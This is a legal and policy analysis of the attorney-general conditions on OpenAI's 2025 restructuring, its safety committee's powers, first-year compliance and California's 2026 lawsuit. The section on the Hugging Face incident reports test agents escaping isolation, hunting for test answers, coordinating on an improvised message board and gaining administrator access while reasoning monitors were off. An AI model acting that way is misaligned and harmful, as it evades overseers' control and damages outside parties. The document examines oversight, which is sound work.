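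However, the SSC is a committee of the Foundation, and the PBC is a separate company. Before October 2025, the nonprofit ran the whole business, so its committee could stop a release much as any company's board could. A stockholder's committee normally has no such power. Paragraph 9 therefore requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. Delaware law allows such a contract. Since August 2024, section 122(18) of the General Corporation Law has let a corporation promise a stockholder not to take specified actions without someone's approval.

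OpenAI has not published the contract, and the word "effective" does not settle whether the PBC must obtain approval before every release or may proceed unless the SSC objects. In the second case, the committee could not stop a release it learned about too late. The right must also match "current practice" before the restructuring. The SSC's earlier authority comes from an unpublished resolution of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024. Bonta's office is entitled to a copy of the contract and any material amendments, so it should know much more than outsiders.

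It is also unclear whether the SSC can stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally. The most severe measure in paragraph 11 is "halting the release of models or AI systems", and OpenAI could argue that halting training goes beyond this. The SSC could reply that paragraph 9 covers model development as well as deployment, and that pausing training is a way of reducing risk. The distinction between release and internal use became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment before the company had released the models behind them.

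If the PBC released a model against the SSC's orders, the Foundation could sue for breach of contract and ask a court to suspend the release. It could also remove the PBC's directors, whom only it can appoint. Stockholders with two-thirds of the votes can remove directors too, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain. Investors could use this power against a PBC director who put safety ahead of profit, but that director would keep any seat on the Foundation's board or the SSC.

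In November 2025 the SSC had four part-time members, Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and no permanent staff. The Foundation's warrant pays out only if the PBC's share price rises sharply, which gives the Foundation another financial reason to favor speed. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC's decisions on releases. As a committee of a charity, the SSC should consider the money only for what it could do for the mission, but a member could sincerely believe that a larger endowment would benefit humanity more than another month of testing.

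### What the attorneys general are entitled to know

Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's staff twice a year. Senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter, and more often if needed. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The state also receives the SSC contract, notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, and notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes in the PBC's mission or control.

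None of this expressly requires OpenAI to report a safety incident. If a model escaped its test environment the day after a quarterly meeting, OpenAI might argue that it could wait until the next meeting to report it. Bonta could answer that news of a serious escape is not "timely" three months later. The agreement does not list reportable events or set a deadline for reporting them, but SB 53, California's AI safety statute, does both. It gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

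The agreement does not create an outside monitor either. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice. If he wanted independent engineers to examine a dangerous model, his office would have to pay for them.

These rights add to the attorney general's power to demand documents under charity law. He may not know what to demand until someone mentions a problem, and regular meetings give the state more chances to hear of one. An executive who gave misleading answers at a meeting would also expose the company to a new legal risk. But the public learns what happened at the meetings only if one side discloses it.

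### Is the California agreement a contract?

The document's terms suggest that both sides meant to create legal duties. The words "It is therefore agreed" introduce OpenAI's commitments, and the attorney general promised in return not to object to the restructuring. The parties named the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes and accepted its jurisdiction. The agreement has no expiry date, and ending it requires both sides' written consent. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator who cowrote Not For Private Gain's statement on the restructuring, told 80,000 Hours that the attorneys general can now sue over violations of the conditions themselves.

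OpenAI's best counterargument is that the same document calls the company's commitments "Representations". A representation is usually a statement of fact on which someone else relies, so OpenAI could argue that if a representation was true when made, the company has no duty to keep it true. The attorney general also "understands" that OpenAI will carry out the representations "as part of the Recapitalization", which could suggest that OpenAI's obligations ended when the deal closed.

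That argument is weak for most of the paragraphs in the table because they require future actions, such as annual reports, quarterly meetings and having a director in place within a year. California courts try to give effect to every part of a contract, and these paragraphs would have no effect if OpenAI's duties had ended in October 2025. The argument is stronger for paragraphs that describe the new structure, such as the one on what the certificate contains.

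The remedy is a bigger problem, because the agreement sets no fine for a breach and the state would struggle to prove a financial loss if OpenAI skipped a meeting or a training session. Bonta would have to ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. A judge could easily order OpenAI to publish a report or give notice. But section 3390 of California's Civil Code bars specific performance if a contract's terms are too uncertain to establish exactly what a party must do. That would probably defeat a claim based on the paragraph about teenagers.

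The agreement is also not a court judgment, so if OpenAI broke it, the state could not go straight to a judge and ask for contempt sanctions. The state would first have to sue, prove a breach and win an order, and the court could punish OpenAI for contempt only if the company then disobeyed that order. This could take many months, although Bonta could ask for a temporary order in the meantime.

The agreement's terms apply "only to the Parties", so outsiders such as a child's parent or a rival developer could not sue OpenAI for breaking it. They could complain to the attorney general, but he might not act.

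### Does the agreement bind the PBC?

Many of the promises are about what the PBC will do, but the PBC is not a party to the agreement, which is between the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., now the OpenAI Foundation. The agreement defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit's subsidiaries but limits "Parties" to the nonprofit and the attorney general. A lawyer from an OpenAI subsidiary signed for the nonprofit, and OpenAI filed the PBC's certificate the next day.

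A company is not usually bound by a contract just because its controlling stockholder signed it. If the PBC refused to publish an annual report, it could argue that it never promised one. The Foundation could add that section 3390 also bars specific performance of a promise to get a third person to act.

Bonta would have good replies. The PBC took over the business under a restructuring that went ahead because of these promises, so a court might not let it accept the benefit and reject the obligations. The Foundation can also replace the PBC's board, so the PBC is very different from an ordinary third party. Even if a court could not order the PBC to publish the report, it might order the Foundation to use its powers to make the PBC do so.

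Having the PBC sign the agreement would have taken almost no effort and would have avoided this dispute. The PBC is clearly bound by its certificate and by any contracts it has signed with the Foundation, which include the most important safety terms. The doubt is mainly about whether it is also bound by the terms on the annual report, the quarterly meetings with executives and the independence of its board.

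### What if an attorney general withdrew the non-objection?

Before the restructuring closed, an attorney general's objection could have led to a lawsuit to stop it. Withdrawing a decision not to object now would let an attorney general ask a court to undo or change the deal, but would not reverse it automatically.

In the California agreement, Attorney General Bonta's promise not to object depends on three conditions: no material change required OpenAI to update the information it provided, OpenAI left out no material facts, and the nonprofit's board approved the deal. These conditions mostly concern what happened before closing, so a missed report in 2026 would not violate any of them. Obsolete describes both attorneys general as relying on OpenAI to meet all the conditions they set. On that reading, a serious later breach could also justify withdrawing the promise. On either reading, Bonta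 "reserves all rights and waives none", so he can still sue the Foundation's directors under charity law without withdrawing the promise.

A court would be very reluctant to unwind the restructuring. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Not For Private Gain, and the new investors had no part in any earlier deception. Returning to the old structure would mean canceling or converting their shares. A judge would find it easier to repair a specific wrong. For example, if OpenAI had hidden a valuation showing that the Foundation deserved a larger stake, the court could order the PBC to issue the Foundation more shares. If OpenAI had misdescribed the SSC's powers, the court could order a stronger contract.

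The threat of withdrawal could still help in negotiations, especially before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The company would have to warn investors about a dispute with a state over its structure, and might accept new safety terms to end the dispute.

### Assessments at signing

The attorneys general presented the conditions as a success. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Delaware Attorney General Jennings said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". According to Not For Private Gain, she also told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

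Outside lawyers were more cautious. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*) that the SSC is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. He thought much would depend on who its members were and how closely they were tied to OpenAI. Whitmer thought the greatest loss was that the PBC could now commercialize AGI, which the nonprofit had reserved the right to govern. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, was more positive. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the PBC form is "a clear and durable vehicle" for goals beyond shareholder gains.

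Critics who doubted the Foundation's independence thought its formal powers would matter little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of EyesOnOpenAI, told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a more independent safety committee. thezvi regarded the financial terms as theft from the charity but thought the control provisions were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI became a PBC. He doubted that they would survive constant pressure from the business.

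Fried and Reiter raised the opposite concern in May 2026, that the Foundation's directors might do too much. Investors cannot dismiss the directors, and Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's history shows the danger. In 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, apparently in part because of its safety mission. The company nearly collapsed, Altman returned, and all but one of the original directors left. Some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors.

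If the SSC halted a major release, employees and investors might revolt as they did in 2023. But a halt is a much smaller step than firing a chief executive, and the committee can lift it once the company has fixed the problem. The committee could also cite a written power that two states had insisted on, which the board did not have in 2023.

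## What happened to OpenAI's promises in the first year?

OpenAI kept most of the promises that outsiders could check. In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 commitments in the 2025 conditions. It rated five as compliant and eight as presumed compliant, generally because it had seen no sign of a breach. It found three possible violations and no clear ones. The other four commitments were uncertain, not yet due or only partly fulfilled.

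Not For Private Gain has opposed OpenAI's restructuring from the start. Tyler Whitmer, who signed the review, also represents the nonprofits in the Irreplaceable Education Fund lawsuit against OpenAI and its rivals. The review's favorable ratings are therefore more persuasive than its unfavorable ones.

The table follows the review, with one later appointment added.

| Term (California paragraph) | What the public record shows | What critics infer or cannot check |
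|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, mission and OpenAI Charter (1, 3, 4) | OpenAI is still in San Francisco, has the same mission and still publishes the Charter | How OpenAI would carry out the Charter's promise to assist a safer rival |
| Foundation's power over PBC directors (2) | The Foundation still holds the Class N stock | Whether it uses its control in practice |
| Approval and notice of major changes (7, 19) | The PBC has not amended its certificate | Whether any other step needed approval |
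| Mission-only clause (8) | The clause is in the certificate | Critics infer from security incidents that safety does not come first |
| SSC's approval right (9) | The SSC is still a committee of the Foundation's board | Whether the secret contract is in force, and what it covers |
| Power to halt a release (11) | The SSC formally asked for two delays | Which models, when and why |
| Teenagers (12) | OpenAI introduced parental controls and a ChatGPT for teenagers | Some experts and state officials consider the protections inadequate |
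| Staff and resources (13) | The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 | Critics infer that the SSC has no staff of its own |
| Second Foundation-only director (14) | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 | Critics infer that OpenAI wanted good publicity |
| Independent majority on the PBC's board (15) | Sam Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI | Critics doubt the independence of five others |
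| Annual mission report (17) | None by September 2026 | What the first report will cover |
| Meetings with the states and directors' training (18, 21) | Nothing | Whether they took place |

The attorneys general can fill some of these gaps because they attend the meetings and are entitled to see the SSC's contract. The public depends more on the annual mission report. It is unclear whether OpenAI published the first one before the one-year mark on 28 October. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to explain in the report how the SSC learned of safety incidents and whether it reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. But the conditions only require the report to show progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could leave out both topics and still comply.

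### The Foundation's directors

Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions. He joined the Foundation's board seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who serves only on that board. California's version of the requirement uses the ambiguous word "current", which might exclude him, but even *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, accepts that he qualifies.

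The assessment calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests OpenAI made it in response to the uproar over its safety practices. The timing fits that explanation, but the condition does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

The Foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board. If the Foundation considered replacing the PBC's directors after a safety failure, those nine would be voting on their own jobs. The other two, Christiano and Kolter, could not outvote them, but they could still question executives, have their objections recorded in the minutes and perhaps sue as dissenting directors.

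Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the agreement lets the PBC's board decide which outside interests compromise a director's independence. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties for six of the nine directors who sit on both boards, so only three of them would be independent if such ties were disqualifying. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo, David Vélez and Robin Vince lead businesses that are OpenAI customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a fund for AI data centers, and Altman has invested in OpenAI's suppliers.

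*OpenAI Report Card* describes a "pattern of self-dealing". It reports that Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the California agreement. These holdings create an obvious conflict of interest, but to prove self-dealing, a critic would also need to know who approved each contract, what they knew and whether the terms were fair. In its May request to Bonta, which the Economic Security Project published, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition also asked him to check whether the Foundation's adherence to its commitments gave enough protection against such conflicts.

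### The Safety and Security Committee at work

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has any effect comes from testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. In May 2026, the committee's chair, Kolter, testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had caused delays at other times, and he reported no resistance from the company.

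This sworn testimony from a participant contradicts the view that the committee exists only on paper. But Not For Private Gain's account does not date the two requests, and one or both may have come before the 2025 conditions, since the SSC already had its authority in September 2024. The requests also did not test whether the SSC could stop a release that management was determined to make, because the company agreed to wait.

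In September 2026, Not For Private Gain still found no public evidence that the SSC had any staff. The Foundation had no chief executive either. Most of the hires it had announced were for grantmaking, on which it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, and the Foundation may not need its own. But the SSC needs people to check the PBC's safety work, and the PBC's own employees are poorly placed to do that.

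*OpenAI Report Card* overstates the agreement by saying it requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Paragraph 13 puts that duty on the PBC, which may not have broken its promise if the Foundation never asked for committee staff. An attorney general could instead ask whether the Foundation's directors had neglected their own duty to the mission.

### Did OpenAI drop "safety" from its mission?

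*OpenAI Report Card* also says that OpenAI "quietly dropped" references to safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. The tax filings described earlier support this claim, because the word "safely" disappeared from them, but a new description on a tax form does not amend a certificate of incorporation. Fortune counted six changes to the mission statement in nine years.

The certificates do not show a similar change. The nonprofit's certificate, as restated in 2020, already stated its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The word "safely" appeared only in a later sentence, which said the nonprofit "may also" support distributing the technology. The PBC's certificate has the same mission, and its mission-only clause names safety and security. So the claim is accurate for the tax form but misleading about the directors' legal duties.

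The assessment also wrongly says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. OpenAI disbanded two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring, and the assessment itself says that the four closures took place over about two years. The later closures of the Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams are more relevant to the first year, although the 2025 conditions do not require OpenAI to keep any particular team.

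### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, while testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

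Not For Private Gain's timeline, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, includes several earlier warnings:

- **12 May:** Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began communicating on an improvised message board.
- **27 June:** OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- **4 July:** Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then repaired.
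- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out.

OpenAI later acknowledged that the system it uses to monitor its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. It published a technical report on the incident in August. The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day.

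Not For Private Gain cites the incident as a reason to doubt that OpenAI follows the mission-only clause. The timeline is strong evidence of poor security, but it is weak evidence of a breach because the clause applies only to the PBC's directors. Employees made the known decisions in June and July, and there is no public evidence that the directors discussed the tests. The employees may simply have misjudged the danger. To prove a breach, a plaintiff would need something like a board paper that recommended continuing the tests to protect a launch date.

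The incident reveals a gap in the clause. If the board leaves safety decisions to employees, an engineer could keep a risky test running to meet a deadline without any director having considered profit. A plaintiff could argue that directors run the company through its employees, so they must make sure employees follow the same rule. No court has considered that argument.

A claim that the directors failed to oversee the company would probably fit these facts better. If the minutes showed that the PBC's board had no regular way of hearing about escapes from test environments, the case would resemble the one against Blue Bell's directors. The stockholder would still have to prove bad faith, which is difficult if warnings never got beyond the engineers. The directors could not claim the same ignorance after a later incident, because they have known since July that the safeguards can fail.

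It is not known whether anyone told the SSC about the warnings before the attack. If its members knew that tests were resuming on 7 July and allowed them after proper discussion, the business judgment rule would probably protect them. If they knew nothing, the next step would be to check whether the secret contract required the PBC to inform the committee or get its approval. If it required neither, the SSC would have much less than the "effective approval right" that OpenAI promised.

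Kolter testified about delays to models and requests for data before the committee's final review. The harm in July came from models that OpenAI was still developing. A committee that gets involved only when a release is near cannot prevent that kind of accident, however firmly it uses its power to halt a launch. To get involved sooner, the SSC would have to rely on paragraph 9's reference to model development.

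OpenAI said afterward that the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. In August the company paused a significant share of its work on Astra, a model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities, until that work met stricter security standards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint, OpenAI announced another pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. These pauses are some of the best evidence that OpenAI accepted delay for the sake of safety, but they are much weaker evidence that the Foundation could have imposed a delay if management had resisted.

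### Two states investigate

California was the first of the two states to act. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* linked the subpoena to a series of incidents, and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described it as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later.

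On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Delaware law governs the duties of both boards, so Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings is better placed than her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, to examine what the directors did. Her office could demand the minutes of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and find out when its members first heard of the escapes.

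Both attorneys general could issue subpoenas without the 2025 conditions. But the conditions give California Attorney General Bonta's office access to the Safety and Security Committee contract, so it can compare the committee's formal rights with what happened in July.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court (*People v. OpenAI Foundation*). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses.

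The complaint also describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that held health information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, but not charity or contract law. The opening paragraphs set out the state's case without mentioning the 2025 agreement. Press accounts of the suit describe the same two claims.

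In its complaint, the state blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". That accusation would fit a case about the mission well, because the PBC's directors would have violated the mission-only clause if they had made that choice in a safety decision. But the state can win both of its claims without proving what any director was thinking.

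### The unfair competition claim

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state has to prove only one of the three. Public Citizen and the other nonprofits had used the same law four days earlier, but Bonta does not face their problem with standing.

To prove a fraudulent practice, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people. The complaint says that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The lack of monitoring during the July tests is good evidence against that claim. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI adopted that policy voluntarily, and the 2025 conditions do not require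 OpenAI to follow it. The policy has still become evidence in the state's lawsuit, where the promises OpenAI negotiated with the state have no visible role.

OpenAI could argue that it should not be liable for its safety statements because they were general descriptions of its aims or part of a public debate. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) makes the public-debate argument harder. The California Supreme Court allowed a claim over Nike's public statements about conditions in the factories that made its shoes, because Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers. OpenAI could also defend its count of 27 incidents by showing that it never presented the number as complete, or that it used a narrower definition.

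To decide whether a practice is unfair, courts often weigh its harm against its benefits. OpenAI can plausibly say that someone has to test a model's hacking abilities with its safeguards off to find out how dangerous it is. The state's answer is that OpenAI could have run the test in a more secure environment with people watching. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law. The state might point to laws against breaking into computers, but these usually require knowledge or intent, and OpenAI would say that nobody at the company intended the attack.

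A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted, the maximum for the two defendants would be $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,000 actions the agents took against Hugging Face counted, it would be $85 million. A court could also count misleading statements. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties based on the number of deceptive communications the company made about a medical device. Even $302 million would be tiny for a company of OpenAI's size.

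An injunction could matter much more. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor tests continuously or report escapes promptly. If OpenAI disobeyed, the court could punish it for contempt and the state could seek further penalties of up to $6,000 per violation, neither of which the California agreement provides for.

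### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. It must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. A court can order whoever is responsible to abate it, which means stopping the harm or paying to remove its cause.

California courts have applied this old idea to modern businesses. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, which went toward fixing the problem. The case against OpenAI is easier in one respect, because OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked, while the paint makers had sold their products decades earlier.

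The state's main difficulty is showing harm to the public. The July attack mostly affected one company, which found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. Bonta relies on the threat of worse harm, and raises the concern in the complaint that rogue agents could interfere with power grids and hospital systems (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A judge might accept that 80 losses of control make another attack likely. OpenAI will probably say that its new safeguards have already removed the danger, and if they have, there may be no nuisance left to abate.

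If the state wins, OpenAI would have to make its tests reasonably safe for the public, and so would any other developer that ran similar tests. The court could rule for the state without deciding whether OpenAI's testing served the mission.

### Can the state hold the Foundation liable?

The complaint mostly refers to the Foundation and the PBC together as "OpenAI". The Foundation could argue that it did not run the tests. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court held that a defendant is liable under the Unfair Competition Law for its own part in a practice, not just because of its relationship with the business that carried it out.

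The state could answer that the SSC's job is to oversee the PBC's safety practices, so the Foundation had the power to stop the tests and allowed them to continue. The state would need to show what the committee knew, and it could use the 2025 conditions as evidence of the committee's powers. If the Foundation replied that nobody had told the SSC anything, it would be admitting that its oversight had failed.

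A penalty on the Foundation would also come entirely out of charitable money, and protecting that money is part of Bonta's job. If the state penalized the PBC instead, all of its shareholders, including Microsoft, would bear the loss. The state could avoid penalizing the charity directly by seeking money only from the PBC and asking for an order that makes the Foundation supervise the PBC's tests.

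### Why not sue over the 2025 agreement?

Bonta's office does not explain in the complaint's opening why it chose the general statutes, but they have clear advantages. They carry penalties, apply directly to the PBC and avoid any dispute over whether California can enforce the duties of a Delaware corporation's directors.

Bonta could still ask to add a contract claim, since the agreement names the same San Francisco court for disputes. A California appeals court said in *Puentes v. Wells Fargo* (2008) that a breach of contract can also support an unfair competition claim if the conduct is also unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

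### Did OpenAI withhold information?

In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, treats this obstruction as one of the suit's main accusations.

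In paragraph 18 of the agreement, OpenAI promised "timely information" about its operations, which surely include losing control of agents during a test. If OpenAI could count more than 80 incidents, it probably had a list of them, and the total alone would not help the state much to judge the danger. If the state's account of events is accurate, OpenAI has at least broken the spirit of paragraph 18.

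But the court has not yet tested that account. The lawsuit came only 47 days after the September subpoena, and large companies often take months to hand over documents. They may object that a demand is too broad or withhold legally privileged material. OpenAI could argue that paragraph 18 requires cooperation at regular meetings and does not take away its rights to object and withhold. OpenAI had also told the state about many more incidents than it had disclosed to the public.

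The months before the attack would be a better test of the promise. If the PBC's executives held a quarterly meeting with Bonta's staff in June or early July and did not mention that agents were escaping their controls, OpenAI would find it hard to claim that it had provided timely information. If nobody in the meeting knew about the escapes, the problem would be communication within OpenAI.

The state can ask a court to enforce the subpoena for the missing documents, so it does not need paragraph 18 to get them. The subpoena is also more specific than a promise of timely information.

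### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, in which OpenAI said it had notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

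OpenAI is right that it was not alone, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026. Johnson notes that METR told Congress many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions in prompts, to control test models. If OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, a judge may hesitate to call them unreasonable.

However, the same argument could help the state, because if every lab knew that models might escape, OpenAI would find it harder to say it could not have foreseen the attack. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI's incident involved far more coordination among agents than the other incidents, and that OpenAI had found early signs of trouble and failed to fix the problem properly.

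In his newsletter on 22 November, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A year earlier he had said his agreement with the company would ensure it prioritized safety. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before 16 December.

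## How have attorney-general conditions on other nonprofit deals been enforced?

California sued OpenAI without relying on the 2025 agreement, so no judge has yet had to interpret it. Hospital sales offer the best evidence of how such promises fare. Many American hospitals are charities, and when a business buys one, the state attorney general often reviews the deal and asks the buyer for commitments, such as keeping an emergency room open. Some of these commitments have led to lawsuits.

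### HCA's promises in North Carolina

HCA Healthcare, the country's largest for-profit hospital company, bought the nonprofit Mission Health system in western North Carolina for $1.5 billion in 2019. The state's attorney general, Josh Stein, reviewed the purchase agreement, negotiated changes and issued a letter of non-objection, much as Delaware later did for OpenAI. The proceeds went to a new charity, Dogwood Health Trust, which can enforce HCA's commitments. The attorney general can sue in Dogwood's place if it fails to act within 40 days of his notice.

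The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Key terms before and after Attorney General's Office negotiations* shows that Stein's changes made many promises more concrete. The original agreement required "OB/GYN Services" at a hospital in McDowell County without defining them. The final version lists twelve requirements, including the ability to perform a cesarean within 30 minutes of deciding on one. HCA also promised to keep providing services at the smaller local hospitals for ten years instead of five, and to get an independent monitor's consent before ending any of those services.

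Stein did not change the clause on Mission Hospital, the system's main hospital in Asheville. It committed HCA for ten years to "not discontinue the provision of" certain services, including cancer, emergency and trauma care. The agreement does not specify whether cutting a service to a fraction of its former size would count as discontinuing it.

People on both sides of the review knew about this gap. Mission's chief executive had pressed HCA for broader wording but settled for a list of services. Before Stein approved the sale, a lawyer on his team told her colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels, but "[t]hat's not what the APA [the purchase agreement] says."

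### Who checked on HCA

Dogwood's first monitor, Gibbins Advisers, found HCA compliant every year, according to Carolina Public Press, although it raised two possible problems that were over by the end of 2020. In 2024 Dogwood replaced Gibbins with Affiliated Monitors, which has reported potential breaches for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Conditions at the hospital may have worsened between the two firms' reviews, but the contrast also suggests that the findings depend heavily on who does the monitoring. Stein had already sued by the time Affiliated started work, and much of his evidence came from federal inspectors and from sworn statements by patients, nurses and doctors.

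HCA also reports on its own compliance each year. In its 2024 report, the company said it had kept all its promises and did not mention the state's lawsuit, according to Mountain Xpress' *HCA hands itself a clean bill of health for Mission sale agreement*.

Getting information from HCA has been difficult. Clifford (2026) reports that the lead monitor, Gerald Coyne, said Mission withheld some records as privileged or proprietary and declined to produce others. HCA said it had provided everything the monitor asked for. In 2023, HCA's lawyers told Stein that his investigative demand was "legally improper and unenforceable" because his investigative powers did not cover compliance with a contract (Asheville Watchdog's *HCA lawyers blast AG's investigative demand as legally improper*). OpenAI would find that argument harder to make because the OpenAI Foundation is still a charity under state supervision,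 while HCA is an ordinary business.

### Three years in court

Stein sued HCA for breach of contract on 14 December 2023. He alleged that understaffing and the loss of doctors had degraded emergency and cancer care so badly that HCA had in effect discontinued them. Oncologists employed by Mission saw 128 new patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023. A nurse testified that one part of the emergency department could have 30 patients per nurse. HCA replied that it had only promised not to eliminate a service altogether.

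Judge Julianna Theall Earp ruled on both sides' requests for judgment without a trial in the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026), issued on 27 July. She found both readings of "shall not discontinue" reasonable and the evidence of what the parties had meant in 2018 contradictory, so that question must go to trial. She agreed with the state that a hospital "provides" a service only if it actually makes the service available to patients, rejecting HCA's argument that it is enough to supply the rooms, equipment and staff for any doctor who chooses to use them. She dismissed a claim about ear, nose and throat surgery because the state had identified no evidence for it.

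The promise on trauma care was easier to assess because it referred to an outside standard. HCA had to keep the service "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program", and the American College of Surgeons' manual for such programs allows at most two intensive care patients per nurse. But the word "generally" left it unclear how often HCA could exceed that limit. Mission's chief nursing officer testified that the intensive care unit did so fewer than four times a month. Earp thought even about four times a month might be too often, and left the question for trial.

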